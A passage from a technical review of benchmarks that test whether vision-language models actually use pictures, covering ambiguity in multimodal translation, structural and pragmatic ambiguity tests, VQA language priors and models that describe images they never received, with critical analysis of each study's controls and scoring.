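Qwen3.5-27B gets 38% of the items right from the text alone, so the picture adds only about 8 percentage points, or 96 items. This text-only control is needed to separate the effect of the picture from lucky or well-informed guesses. The results with random pictures also show that not just any picture would help.

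The 8-point drop comes mostly from the sentence-level items, where removing the picture lowers Qwen3.5-27B from 57.05% to 35.58%, a loss of 67 items. The other 836 test items, which are single words and collective nouns, account for about 29 of the 96 items lost overall, so the picture adds only 3 or 4 percentage points there. This could mean that the model often doesn't use the picture when translating single words, or that many of these captions are ambiguous only in theory and the most obvious reading is usually correct.

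Collective nouns were the hardest, with scores of 12.50% for Qwen3.5-27B and 16.02% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. One example suggests that the standard is very demanding. A caption mentions an "object", the picture shows a woman holding a paddle, and the translation must say "paddle" to be counted as correct. Chinese has an ordinary word for "object", *wuti*, and a model that uses it gets no credit even though its translation is faithful. The "team" of skiers or sled dogs described earlier is different, because German requires a choice between two words. The low scores show that VLMs rarely make a general noun more specific by default, but many translators wouldn't either.

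### Training a model to write out what it sees

Pan and colleagues also tried to improve the results by training. They took 1,352 of the word-level items and trained models in two ways. Ordinary training used only the caption, the picture and the correct translation. The other method added written reasoning in six steps. The model describes the parts of the picture that correspond to the caption, drafts a translation, lists terms that are still ambiguous, looks at the picture again, changes only those terms, and checks the result. The table shows the percentage of test items with every ambiguity resolved:

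| Model | Training | All test items | Sentence-level | Collective nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 39.8 | 51.3 | 12.2 |
| | Translations | 42.5 | 52.6 | 14.5 |
| | Reasoning and translations | 46.1 | 60.3 | 27.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | None | 39.8 | 50.0 | 12.2 |
| | Translations | 43.8 | 55.4 | 14.9 |
| | Reasoning and translations | 48.8 | 59.0 | 32.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | None | 39.7 | 47.4 | 12.2 |
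| | Translations | 42.6 | 51.3 | 12.9 |
| | Reasoning and translations | 50.0 | 60.6 | 32.9 |

The training data contained no sentence-level items or collective nouns, so the gains in the last two columns are on kinds of ambiguity the models had not been trained on. After training, InternVL3-8B scored slightly higher than the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, which had no such training. For the two smaller models, the team tested whether reasoning beat ordinary training by more than chance. It did for both models on collective nouns, but only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on sentence-level items.

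On word-level items like those in the training data, reasoning made little difference, and it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 49.3% to 46.9%. The team examined 126 cases in which ordinary training gave the right answer and reasoning did not. In 109 of them, the model started with a correct reading and then replaced it with a wrong one. In one case, it first understood "iPod's touch" as a touch screen, but then changed the translation to describe someone physically touching something. Only four of the errors came from misreading the picture.

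The team ran the controls with missing and random pictures only on models without the extra training, so the controls don't establish whether the reasoning makes models use the picture more. It plausibly does for "paddle", which nobody could guess from "object". But some of the improvement could come from learning that the test rewards specific nouns, and running the trained models without pictures would show how much.

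### Deciding when to look

A model doesn't need to examine the picture for every sentence, and doing so sometimes makes its translations worse. In *Detect, Disambiguate, and Translate*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested DeDiT, a prompt that has the model first check whether the sentence contains a word whose translation is ambiguous from the text alone. If it does, the model explains what the picture shows about that word before translating. Otherwise, it translates directly.

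On CoMMuTE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the meaning shown in the picture in 82.5% of cases with an ordinary prompt and 85.6% with DeDiT, averaged over six languages. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model's translation was more similar to the right reference than to the wrong one. A system that ignores the pictures would score 50%, as with perplexity. By the formula in the previous section, 82.5% means that Claude got both pictures of a pair right for at least 65% of the sentences. The corresponding minimum for VGAMT in French was 34%, although the measure was different.

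That difference also affects the headline 25-point improvement over ZeroMMT that Liu and colleagues report, because their figures for the older systems appear to be perplexity scores. The 3-point gain from the prompt is a fairer measure of what DeDiT adds, since it compares two scores from the same model, calculated the same way.

The results were different for the ordinary captions in Multi30K. Averaged over French, German and Czech, Claude scored 41.7 BLEU with text only, 39.2 with the image and an ordinary prompt, and 42.7 with the DeDiT prompt. Few Multi30K captions require the image for a correct translation, so most of the 2.5-point drop with the ordinary prompt probably has nothing to do with ambiguity. The image may have led the model to describe the scene or to word the translation more freely.

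DeDiT saves only the work of writing an explanation. The model still receives the image every time and has to process it before deciding whether the image is needed. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the model skipped the explanation. On words from Lala and Specia's dataset, Claude correctly detected the ambiguity in only 70% of the German cases and 73% of the French ones.

The router by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, first estimates the probability that a sentence needs its picture. If the probability is at least 50%, the translation model, Qwen3.5-9B, gets the sentence and the picture. Otherwise it gets only the sentence.

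The router skipped 53.8% of the images on 344 test sentences. The table compares this with using all or none of them. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, scores a translation by comparing it with the source text and a reference translation.

| Method | Images used | COMET | COMET, "vision needed" sentences | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 0% | 85.75 | 82.79 | 40.56 |
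| Router | 46.2% | 87.47 | 86.26 | 41.53 |
| Every image | 100% | 87.79 | 86.85 | 41.93 |

The router keeps 84% of the COMET gain with fewer than half the images. The gain over text only is statistically significant for COMET but not for BLEU. Neither score differs significantly from the score with every image, but Wang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the two methods are equally good. The data are compatible with a COMET loss of up to 0.75 points. Processing was 19% to 46% faster, depending on how many sentences the system handled at once.

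An unusually high share of the test set's sentences, 47%, need the picture. The router sent 85% of these to the multimodal path, along with about 12% of the sentences that were clear from the text. If only 5% of the sentences needed a picture, which is more typical of captions, the router would skip about 84% of the images at the same error rates.

The router mostly wastes time when it loads an unnecessary picture, but skipping a necessary one can ruin the translation. For example, it judged the text sufficient for "I know – good job there are showers", and the model translated "showers" as shower cubicles. With the picture, the model would have correctly translated the word as rain.

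A router that followed the human-checked labels perfectly would score only 0.19 COMET points more, so better labels would not help much. Choosing whichever translation scored higher, with the image or without it, would add nearly 1.5 points and use only 41.6% of the images. This is impossible in practice because it requires the reference translation, but it shows that a model may not translate a sentence any better with its picture, even when the sentence needs one.

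Wang and colleagues reused the same router with three other VLMs. With InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, routing scored about 0.4 COMET points lower than using every image. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, it scored 0.37 points higher, because images lowered that model's scores on unambiguous sentences.

### What BLEU and COMET miss

BLEU and COMET score translations without using the image. Correcting one ambiguous word barely changes an average score, as on Multi30K, and differences in word order, synonyms and style can easily have a larger effect.

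COMET is better than BLEU at recognising paraphrases, and it can detect a wrong meaning when the sentence is short. For "The dummies need to be cleaned", the translation that meant mannequins scored 57.6 and the one that meant babies' dummies scored 98.0.

However, BLEU or COMET scores over a whole test set can fall while disambiguation improves. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, LLaVA-7B, on Multi30K with and without written reasoning. Averaged over French, German and Czech, the version with reasoning chose the right meaning more often on CoMMuTE (67.8% against 63.8%) but scored lower on COMET (86.2 against 88.0). On VIDA, reasoning raised the share of fully resolved items for InternVL3-14B from 42.6% to 50.0%, while BLEU fell from 51.2 to 49.6 and COMET rose by less than half a point.

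Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova found the opposite problem in a small case study, where scores rose without any real improvement. They wrote two passages of technical documentation for an invented maker of heavy vehicles and drew one figure relevant to only one of them. When GPT-4o translated the other passage into Russian, adding the irrelevant figure raised BLEU from 17.7 to 41.2, but a human check found no meaningful improvement. With the relevant passage, adding the figure raised Qwen3-VL's BLEU from 7.6 to 11.2, although the model had only replaced one wrong word for an engine's manifold ("cuff") with another ("cylinder head"). Two passages are too few to tell how often this happens, but they show that a misleading change in score can be large.

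The disambiguation gap avoids much of this by subtracting the score against the wrong reference. It still depends on wording, since the two references may differ in more than the ambiguous word, and most datasets lack the second reference it requires. A judge such as VIDA's needs only the intended meaning of each phrase, but the result depends on the judge and on how specific that meaning is. All of these measures still need a control without the picture, because a text-only guess can be scored as correct on any of them.

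### Newer models

Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since overtaken. *ImgMT* includes more recent systems, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3, and asks whether a picture helps them translate the labels in diagrams, maps and infographics from Wikimedia Commons. The models received the exact English text of the labels in every condition. They also received either the full picture, a version with everything except the text removed, or no picture. The scores are in chrF:

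| Model | Full picture | Text layer only | No picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.30 | 62.46 | 62.29 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.95 | 63.08 | 62.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.94 | 57.60 | 58.04 |
| Qwen3.5 (122 billion parameters) | 57.43 | 57.84 | 60.18 |

For the first three models, the differences are at most half a point and could be noise. Qwen3.5 did significantly better without a picture. It lost almost as much with the text layer alone as with the full picture, so the drawings can't be the main cause. As with Gemini on CoMMuTE, being given an image at all seems to have disturbed the translation.

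About 60% of the labels in the dataset are proper names, and most of the others are short noun phrases that may have only one sensible translation, so these results don't show that newer models fail to use pictures. The researchers conclude that their dataset is poorly suited to measuring what images contribute. CoMMuTE or VIDA would be a better test, but there seem to be no published results on either for GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 or the strongest models of December 2026.

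## Ambiguity tests outside translation

A translation test can detect an ambiguity only if the target language forces a choice. For example, "a horse and a bird flying" doesn't specify whether the horse is flying too, and neither does the French *un cheval et un oiseau en vol*, so a French translator doesn't have to decide. Tests in which a model directly chooses the reading that fits a picture can cover such sentences. Two of these tests also include newer models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, than most of the translation tests do.

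Most of these tests list the possible readings, and a model may be able to guess the right one from the wording of the list. So high accuracy is weak evidence that the model used the picture, unless the researchers also removed or swapped the picture, or paired each sentence with pictures that require different answers.

### Early tests

In 2015, Berzak and colleagues collected sentences that can be parsed in several ways and filmed short videos of the different readings. In "The woman approached the chair with a bag", the bag could be in her hand or on the chair. A system had to work out which reading a video showed. CoMMuTE later also paired each sentence with more than one reading, using pictures instead of videos.

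Winoground, from 2022, has 400 pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model has to match each caption in a pair with the right picture, and the models of the time did little or no better than chance. Neither caption is ambiguous, but a model that can't tell which picture goes with which word order is unlikely to resolve ambiguities of sentence structure.

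In a 2023 competition on visual word senses, part of the SemEval series, systems received an ambiguous word with a little context, such as "andromeda tree", and had to pick which of ten pictures matched the intended meaning. Because the text determines the meaning and the pictures are the possible answers, success doesn't show that a system can use a picture to interpret text.

### Seven kinds of structural ambiguity

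*LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026) tested current models on 700 structurally ambiguous sentences, 100 of each of seven kinds. The model sees the ambiguous sentence, one picture, and two or three rewordings that each spell out one reading, and has to choose the rewording that fits the picture. For "a horse and a bird flying", the choice is between "the horse is flying too" and "only the bird is flying". One picture shows both animals in the air and the other shows only the bird flying. A language model wrote most of the sentences, starting from examples in an earlier dataset, and DALL-E 3 generated the 1,503 pictures.

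The table shows the percentage of pictures that Gemini 3.1 Pro interpreted correctly, and the percentage of sentences for which it and GPT-5.2 got every picture right. Some of the examples come from the earlier dataset.

| Kind | Example | People, single pictures | Gemini 3.1 Pro, single pictures | Gemini 3.1 Pro, all pictures of a sentence | GPT-5.2, all pictures of a sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
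| Attachment of a verb phrase | The man looked at a boy talking to a telephone | 96.5 | 97.0 | 94 | 90 |
| Attachment of a prepositional phrase | The woman approached the chair with a bag | 92.5 | 94.0 | 88 | 89 |
| Reference of a pronoun | The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is red | 94.5 | 90.0 | 80 | 81 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | The lion eats the chicken. Also the cat. | 89.6 | 83.2 | 67 | 37 |
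| Scope of an adjective | The girl holds the green chair and bag | 89.5 | 90.5 | 82 | 76 |
| Scope of a verb | A horse and a bird flying | 94.5 | 84.5 | 73 | 66 |
| Scope of "and" and "or" | The girl holds the laptop or the pen and the book | 93.3 | 85.0 | 60 | 31 |

Averaged over the seven kinds, Gemini 3.1 Pro got every picture right for 77.7% of the sentences, GPT-5.2 for 67.1%, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, for 64.3%. Lee and colleagues didn't run the models without pictures, but the paired design largely makes up for this, as it does in CoMMuTE, because a model that ignored the pictures would never get every picture right for a sentence.

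The human figures come from two people who checked whether the pictures showed the intended readings. Gemini matches or beats them on three kinds of ambiguity, where its remaining mistakes may be due to faulty pictures. It is about ten points behind them on the scope of verbs, eight on "and" and "or", and six on ellipsis. Gemini also interpreted more of the photorealistic pictures correctly (92.2%) than of the cartoons (83.4%).

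The two people didn't see the ambiguous sentences and evidently didn't need to. The task is therefore to decide which of several clear sentences describes a picture, much as in Winoground, and a model can do it without noticing any ambiguity. This is one reason Gemini's 78% isn't comparable to the 46% that Qwen3.5-27B scored on VIDA, where the model had to find the right reading itself.

On verb phrases, whenever three of the models gave different readings for a sentence's two pictures, both readings were correct. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, got 65% of single pictures right and both pictures right for 30% of the sentences. By the formula from the section on paired images, it never got both pictures wrong, so it must have chosen the same reading for both pictures in the other 70% of the sentences. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B and the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B also never got both pictures wrong.

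The simpler VGAMT translation system showed almost the same pattern on CoMMuTE, and a strong preference for one reading is the likely cause here too. Lee and colleagues note that the stricter score is generally close to the square or cube of the single-picture score, as if the model judged each picture separately. Gemma 3 27B's stricter score is well below the square, which would be 42%, and a fixed preference explains this better than separate judgments do. Unclear pictures could have a similar effect, but people misjudged only 3.5% of pictures of this kind.

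Ellipsis and the scope of "and" and "or" are the hardest kinds of ambiguity for nearly every model. Sentences with ambiguous scope have three readings, and Lee and colleagues put the chance of guessing all three pictures correctly at 11.1%. The correct figure is one in 27, or 3.7%, so GPT-5.2's score of 31% is far above guessing. In two items, Qwen3-VL-32B recognised the objects in the picture but misjudged what was happening between them. In one, it counted a pen tucked into a girl's clothing as something she was holding. In the other, a lion and a cat were both chasing a chicken, but the model decided that the cat was being chased, apparently because it was a step ahead of the lion.

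These explanations come from the version of Qwen3-VL-32B that writes out its reasoning before answering. It does better than the ordinary version on verb phrases (92.5% of single pictures versus 86.0%) but much worse on "and" and "or" (62.3% versus 78.3%). Training models to reason in writing had similarly mixed results on VIDA.

### When text and picture are both ambiguous

*MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,278 questions in Chinese, English and Malay. Six of its seven question types pair an ambiguous text with a clear picture. The ambiguity may come from related senses of a word (polysemy), unrelated senses (homonymy), grammar, the situation described, specialist knowledge or culture. For example, "666" is praise in Chinese internet slang but the number of the beast in the Bible. A picture of the Forbidden City indicates the slang meaning, and a picture of Notre-Dame indicates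 the biblical one.

In the seventh type, dual ambiguity, the picture is ambiguous too. One text reads "My wife and I met a couple on the boat", and the model has to say which of two women in the picture is the speaker's wife. The picture shows an older and a younger couple, and the text also gives the speaker's age, so the model needs both the picture and the text to identify her.

| Model | All questions | Homonymy | Dual ambiguity |
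| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO-AWQ | 63.3% | 70.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.1% | 64.0% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.1% | 63.1% | 36.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.4% | 16.0% | 51.1% |

These figures are for the easier version of the test, without extra options designed to confuse the model. As in the other paired tests, a model that ignored the pictures would answer about half of the two-option questions correctly. By that standard, the best models use the pictures somewhat for word senses, but none of the 19 models exceeded 54.3% on dual ambiguity. Claude's 16% on homonymy is too low to be explained by ignoring the pictures, and probably reflects refusals or answers in the wrong format.

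There are reasons to be cautious about other figures in the paper. The text gives the best model an overall score of 67.0%, but the table gives 63.3%. The stricter scores, which credit a model only when it answers every question in a related group correctly, are not comparable between models because they appear to use different numbers of groups. For dual ambiguity, the percentages are consistent with a total of 62 groups for InternVL2.5 but 97 for GPT-4o. The abstract says that models perform substantially worse than humans, but the paper reports no human score.

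Wang, Kang and colleagues tested four models without pictures on the harder version. LLaVA-OneVision fell from 63.8% to zero and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 50.7% to 3.4%, which they take as proof that the picture is essential. But guessing among five options would be right about 20% of the time, so a lack of information can't explain scores this low. The models must have given invalid answers or consistently chosen the confusing options. Scores near 20% would have been better evidence that the models need the picture.

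The paper also describes a prompt that has the model identify the ambiguity, look for evidence that resolves it, and then answer. The prompt raised GPT-4o's score on MUCAR from 53.9% to 66.8%, while an ordinary request to reason step by step raised it only to 56.4%. MMA, an earlier test that supplied some of the items in VIDA, has 261 questions, each with two pictures and a different answer for each picture. On MMA, the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 72% to 84%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 68%. DeDiT, the translation prompt that starts by checking for ambiguity, had a smaller effect, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on CoMMuTE by about three points.

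### Indirect requests and puns

A speaker's purpose can be unclear even when the words and grammar are clear. "This is a disaster!" could be a request to tidy a room or a complaint about something else. *VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) pairs 1,677 such remarks with film stills and frames from head-mounted cameras. GPT-4o drafted the remarks, and people rated and filtered them. The model being tested has to choose what the speaker wants a particular person in the picture to do.

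In one item, the right answer is that the person should move a car that is blocking a fire hydrant. Each item also has three wrong answers. One takes the remark literally, one belongs to a different scene, and one copies the right answer but replaces the key object with something that isn't in the picture. In the car example, a handicapped parking spot replaces the hydrant.

The researchers gave each model the remark alone, the remark with a short caption that the model had written for the picture, or the remark with the picture itself. These are the scores on the film stills:

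| Model | Text only | With caption | With picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 69.5% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.2% | 62.4% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 29.6% | 55.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 11.1% | 25.6% | 46.8% |
| Ovis2 16B | 21.9% | 23.8% | 24.5% |

Chance is 25%. Given only the text, the smallest Qwen model scores 11%, probably because the text alone favors the literal answer. GPT-4o scores 46% on the same text-only test, which suggests that the options make the correct answer easier to guess. Two of the four options are nearly identical, and one of those two is always correct, so guessing between them would score 50%.

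Pictures produce large gains for most models, and these gains are easier to interpret than MUCAR's because the text-only models evidently gave valid answers. But Nam and colleagues didn't test mismatched pictures. Any picture of people in a room might make a model favor practical requests over the literal answer. That could account for part of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's 36-point gain, but it couldn't explain why a model would choose a fire hydrant over a parking spot.

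GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with their own captions than with the pictures. Similarly, in the translation results, a text-only translator did well on CoMMuTE when it received a written description of the picture. Information from a picture seems to influence the answer more once it is in words.

On a sample of 400 items, people chose the right answer 94% of the time, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, did so 72.3% of the time. For most models, the most common mistake was choosing the literal answer, which people did only four times. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

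Puns are an unusual case because the writer intends both meanings. *Can visual language models resolve textual ambiguity with visual cues?* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2024) presents UNPIE, a benchmark of 1,000 puns with translations into other languages. Each pun comes with a generated image of both meanings, to explain the joke, and with images of only one meaning, to indicate the one a translator should keep. Models that received images did better than text-only models.

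### Taking away one input at a time

*TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added sound. Each of its 327 questions comes with a text, a picture and an audio clip, and five annotators checked that no two of the three were enough to determine the answer. The questions form 86 groups, and those within a group share a scene but have different answers. The researchers tested 14 models with every combination of inputs, the most complete set of controls in any of these tests. People also answered a sample of 100 questions for comparison.

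| Input | Gemini 3.1 Pro, single questions | People, single questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole groups | People, whole groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, picture and sound | 90.4% | 95.1% | 71.2% | 91.6% |
| No picture | 87.1% | 72.5% | 57.2% | 70.5% |
| No sound | 82.9% | 68.3% | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| Text only | 85.7% | 41.8% | 42.6% | 18.2% |

With text, pictures and sound (the first row), Gemini's accuracy on single questions looks close to that of people. But removing the picture lowers its accuracy by only 3 points, compared with 23 for people, and it gets 86% right from the text alone. Readers who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate how much the model relies on pictures and sound.

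The controls also raise doubts about the questions. If only the picture or sound changes within a group, a model given only the text must give the same answer each time and fail the group. Gemini nevertheless got 43% of the groups right from text alone, so the texts, questions or options must differ within at least those groups. Kang and colleagues allowed small adjustments to the wording and the number of options, and some may have revealed the answer. People also did not need the picture in 70% of the groups, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every question needs all three inputs.

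Removing the list of options lowered Gemini's accuracy on single questions from 90.4% to 18.4%, while people still got 88.4% right. Kang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the right interpretation but not produce it. The translation results don't suggest a similar drop. On CoMMuTE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote its own translations, and they matched the meaning shown in the picture more than 80% of the time.

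A problem with the output or the scoring seems likely, because removing information should not nearly triple a score. Without options, Gemini got 4.6% of whole groups right with all three inputs and 12.4% when the researchers removed the picture. All 14 models scored higher without the picture. The researchers counted empty and malformed answers as wrong, which may explain some of the difference.

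### Pictures that leave the question open

All the tests so far assume that the picture determines the answer. But if someone asks "What color is the bus?" about a photograph with three buses, a good reply describes all of them or asks which one the person means. A translator can avoid this problem by leaving the question equally vague in French.

*RACQUET* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) contains 500 questions of this kind about real photographs, chosen so that no candidate stands out. Four people answered a sample of 25. They acknowledged the ambiguity in 91% of their replies, about half the time by asking a question and otherwise by describing several candidates. GPT-4o acknowledged it in 43.3% of its replies, the highest rate of any model. LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat described a single candidate, without indicating which one they meant, more than 79% of the time. The models that acknowledged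 the ambiguity did so by listing candidates and never asked a question.

The models often identified the other candidates but left them out of the answer. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o mentioned several candidates in 69% of its replies, yet no model acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 16.1% of its final answers. When a model described only one candidate, it chose the largest or most central one about 77% of the time, versus roughly 50% for a random choice. Inviting the models to say if they needed more information made GPT-4o and, to a lesser extent, LLaVA more likely to acknowledge the ambiguity, but it made Molmo 7B-D less likely to do so.

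Testoni and colleagues did not test the models without pictures or with swapped ones, but a second part of their dataset varies the question while keeping the pictures the same. Each of its 45 generated pictures shows two equally prominent people who differ in gender, ethnicity or disability. When asked "What is the person wearing?", GPT-4o and Molmo 7B-D described both people in all but one case. When asked about "the heroic person" or "the rational person", they usually described only one, mostly the one who fits a stereotype.

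The pictures don't show who is heroic or rational, so the added adjective alone led the models to treat an ambiguous question as if it had a clear answer. Preferences based on wording also limit how well translation systems do on CoMMuTE, but a picture can correct those preferences in that test. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

*Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in instructions to a robot. Its benchmark, JAG-D, has 480 Japanese instructions, each with a picture from the robot's viewpoint and a preceding conversation. An instruction is visually ambiguous when its words are explicit but fit several objects. It is linguistically ambiguous when it uses a pronoun or, as is common in Japanese, leaves out the object.

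The models had two tasks. The first was to judge from the picture and the instruction alone whether the instruction was ambiguous. The second was to draw a box around the intended object, with and without the conversation. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the right box was at least half of the area the two covered together. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Kind of ambiguity | Example | Recognised as ambiguous | Right object, no conversation | Right object, with conversation |
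| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several objects of the same type | Pass me the mug | 32.8% | 55.2% | 62.1% |
| Several objects with the same attribute | Pass me the white object | 54.5% | 52.8% | 67.3% |
| Pronoun | Put it on the table | 96.7% | 21.3% | 63.9% |
| Omitted object | Pass | 100% | 24.2% | 84.5% |

The model almost always detects an ambiguity that is visible in the wording. It recognises only a third of the time that "Pass me the mug" is ambiguous, which requires noticing a second mug in the picture. Cecchinato and colleagues didn't test the models without the picture, so it is unclear whether the near-perfect scores in the last two rows require the picture. A model could achieve those scores by labelling as ambiguous every instruction that has a pronoun or a missing object.

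The conversation helps most with linguistic ambiguity, where it can supply the missing noun. For a quarter of the ambiguous instructions, the conversation contains nothing that identifies the object, so even a perfect model could not always find the right one.

The researchers ran a swap test on the conversation, keeping the picture and the instruction fixed. On ambiguous instructions, replacing the conversation with an irrelevant one lowered the average overlap between the boxes by 0.279, almost exactly as much as removing it (0.280). Shuffling its turns lowered the overlap by only 0.029. The gain therefore comes from the conversation's content, not its length or format. Elliott ran the same kind of test on pictures in 2018, but no one has yet reported one for the pictures in JAG-D.

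## Questions answered with no image at all

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on TRIAD in a no-image test, in which researchers ask a question about a picture but withhold the picture. The test is easy to run and quickly exposes questions that don't need their image. Its results are also easy to overinterpret, because they don't show what a model does when it has the picture, which is what most people want to know.

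### Language priors in visual question answering

The test comes from visual question answering (VQA), in which a system receives a picture and a written question and must answer in words. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the task in *VQA* and published a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers.

Many questions in the VQA dataset were easy to answer without the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". For questions that begin "Do you see a", always answering "yes" gives an accuracy of 87%. One cause is that people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, so they rarely asked whether a picture contained something, such as a clock tower, unless it did.

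Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken these language priors by giving each question a second picture. They showed crowd workers 24 pictures similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. As in CoMMuTE, a model that ignores the pictures must get at least one of the two wrong. But the workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions (few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow, for example), and for about 9% the second picture had the same answer as the first.

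The table shows the accuracy of four models trained on the original data. The first is a language-only baseline, which never receives a picture:

| Model | Original questions | Paired questions | Lead over language-only, original | Lead over language-only, paired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-only | 48.2% | 41.4% | – | – |
| d-LSTM+n-I | 54.4% | 47.6% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 8.9 | 8.9 |
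| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 12.2 | 12.8 |

Every model lost six or seven points, which Goyal and colleagues take as evidence that the models had been exploiting language priors. The last two columns support this, because the models that received pictures kept their lead over the language-only baseline. The pictures therefore contributed about as much on the paired questions as on the original ones, and the drop roughly equals what the wording alone had contributed.

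The pairs also test separately whether a model's answer changes with the picture and whether it answers correctly for both pictures. HieCoAtt gave different answers for the two pictures in 40.1% of the pairs but got both right in only 13.5%. Training on the paired data raised these figures to 50.6% and 17.7%.

### Descriptions of pictures that nobody supplied

A language-only baseline is a separate model trained without pictures. With a modern VLM, researchers can leave out the picture and ask the same model. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and several related models. They call an answer a "mirage" when it confidently describes an image the model never received. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model might add a false detail to a picture it does have.

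The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions in 20 categories and no pictures. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. On average, the models gave confident answers of this kind more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

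GPT-5 judged the answers. The rate counts every answer that neither mentions the missing image nor expresses uncertainty, so a one-word reply counts as much as an invented radiology report. It is for models accessed through an API. Rates were lower in the companies' own chat products, but adding a line stating that one file was attached raised them again.

Asadi and colleagues used a false line like that when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The model named diseases much more often than normal findings, commonly including heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could lead to an alarming diagnosis. But a mirage rate measures only how a model responds to missing images, and a model with a high rate could still make good use of every image it receives.

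### Benchmark scores without the pictures

Their second experiment bears more directly on whether a test measures the use of images. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard benchmarks, two of them based on video, with and without the visual input. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across the benchmarks. The share kept varied more by benchmark, from 60% to 99% when averaged across the models, with the medical benchmarks near the top. GPT-5.1 answered 48% of questions correctly without images even on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions whose makers had filtered out those that text-only models could solve.

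They also trained what they call a super-guesser, a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 100,000 questions from the training set of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Alibaba had released the Qwen model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions beforehand.

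This is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of reading X-rays, but much weaker evidence about the frontier models that the super-guesser beat. Training on 100,000 similar questions can teach a model which options the benchmark's makers tend to mark as correct, so a model without that training may score lower even if it uses the X-rays.

Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 after telling it that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess with a reason. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower with the notice in 23 of the 30 subjects and higher in 5. They conclude that a model answering as if it had a picture uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess.

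That is one possible explanation, but the instruction also asked the model to justify its choice, which could itself affect accuracy, and the comparison used only one model. It is more certain that developers will miss some questions that don't need an image if they look for them by asking a model to guess, as they often do.

### Subtracting chance

The mirage score isn't corrected for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that guessed at random without the scans would get about 50% right. If it got 75% right with them, its mirage score would be about 67%, even though it had learned nothing from the wording.

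A simple model of guessing gives a correction. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the others. If a random guess is right with probability "chance", then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × chance

and solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Without images, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly, or 47.9%. With images, it answered 76.0% correctly. Its mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, is therefore 63%. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. Correcting for this gives a score k, which is 0 at chance and 1 when every answer is right. GPT-5.1's k is 0.306 without images and 0.680 with them, so the corrected ratio is 45%.

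The correction also reverses a comparison made by Asadi and colleagues, who stress that accuracy without images was always greater than the extra accuracy that images brought. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, accuracy was 47.9% without images, and images added 28.1 points. In terms of k, the text accounts for 30.6 points and the images add 37.4.

The same calculation works for two medical benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM (clinical cases) and MicroVQA (microscopy), whose questions have up to five options. The table takes chance as 20% for both:

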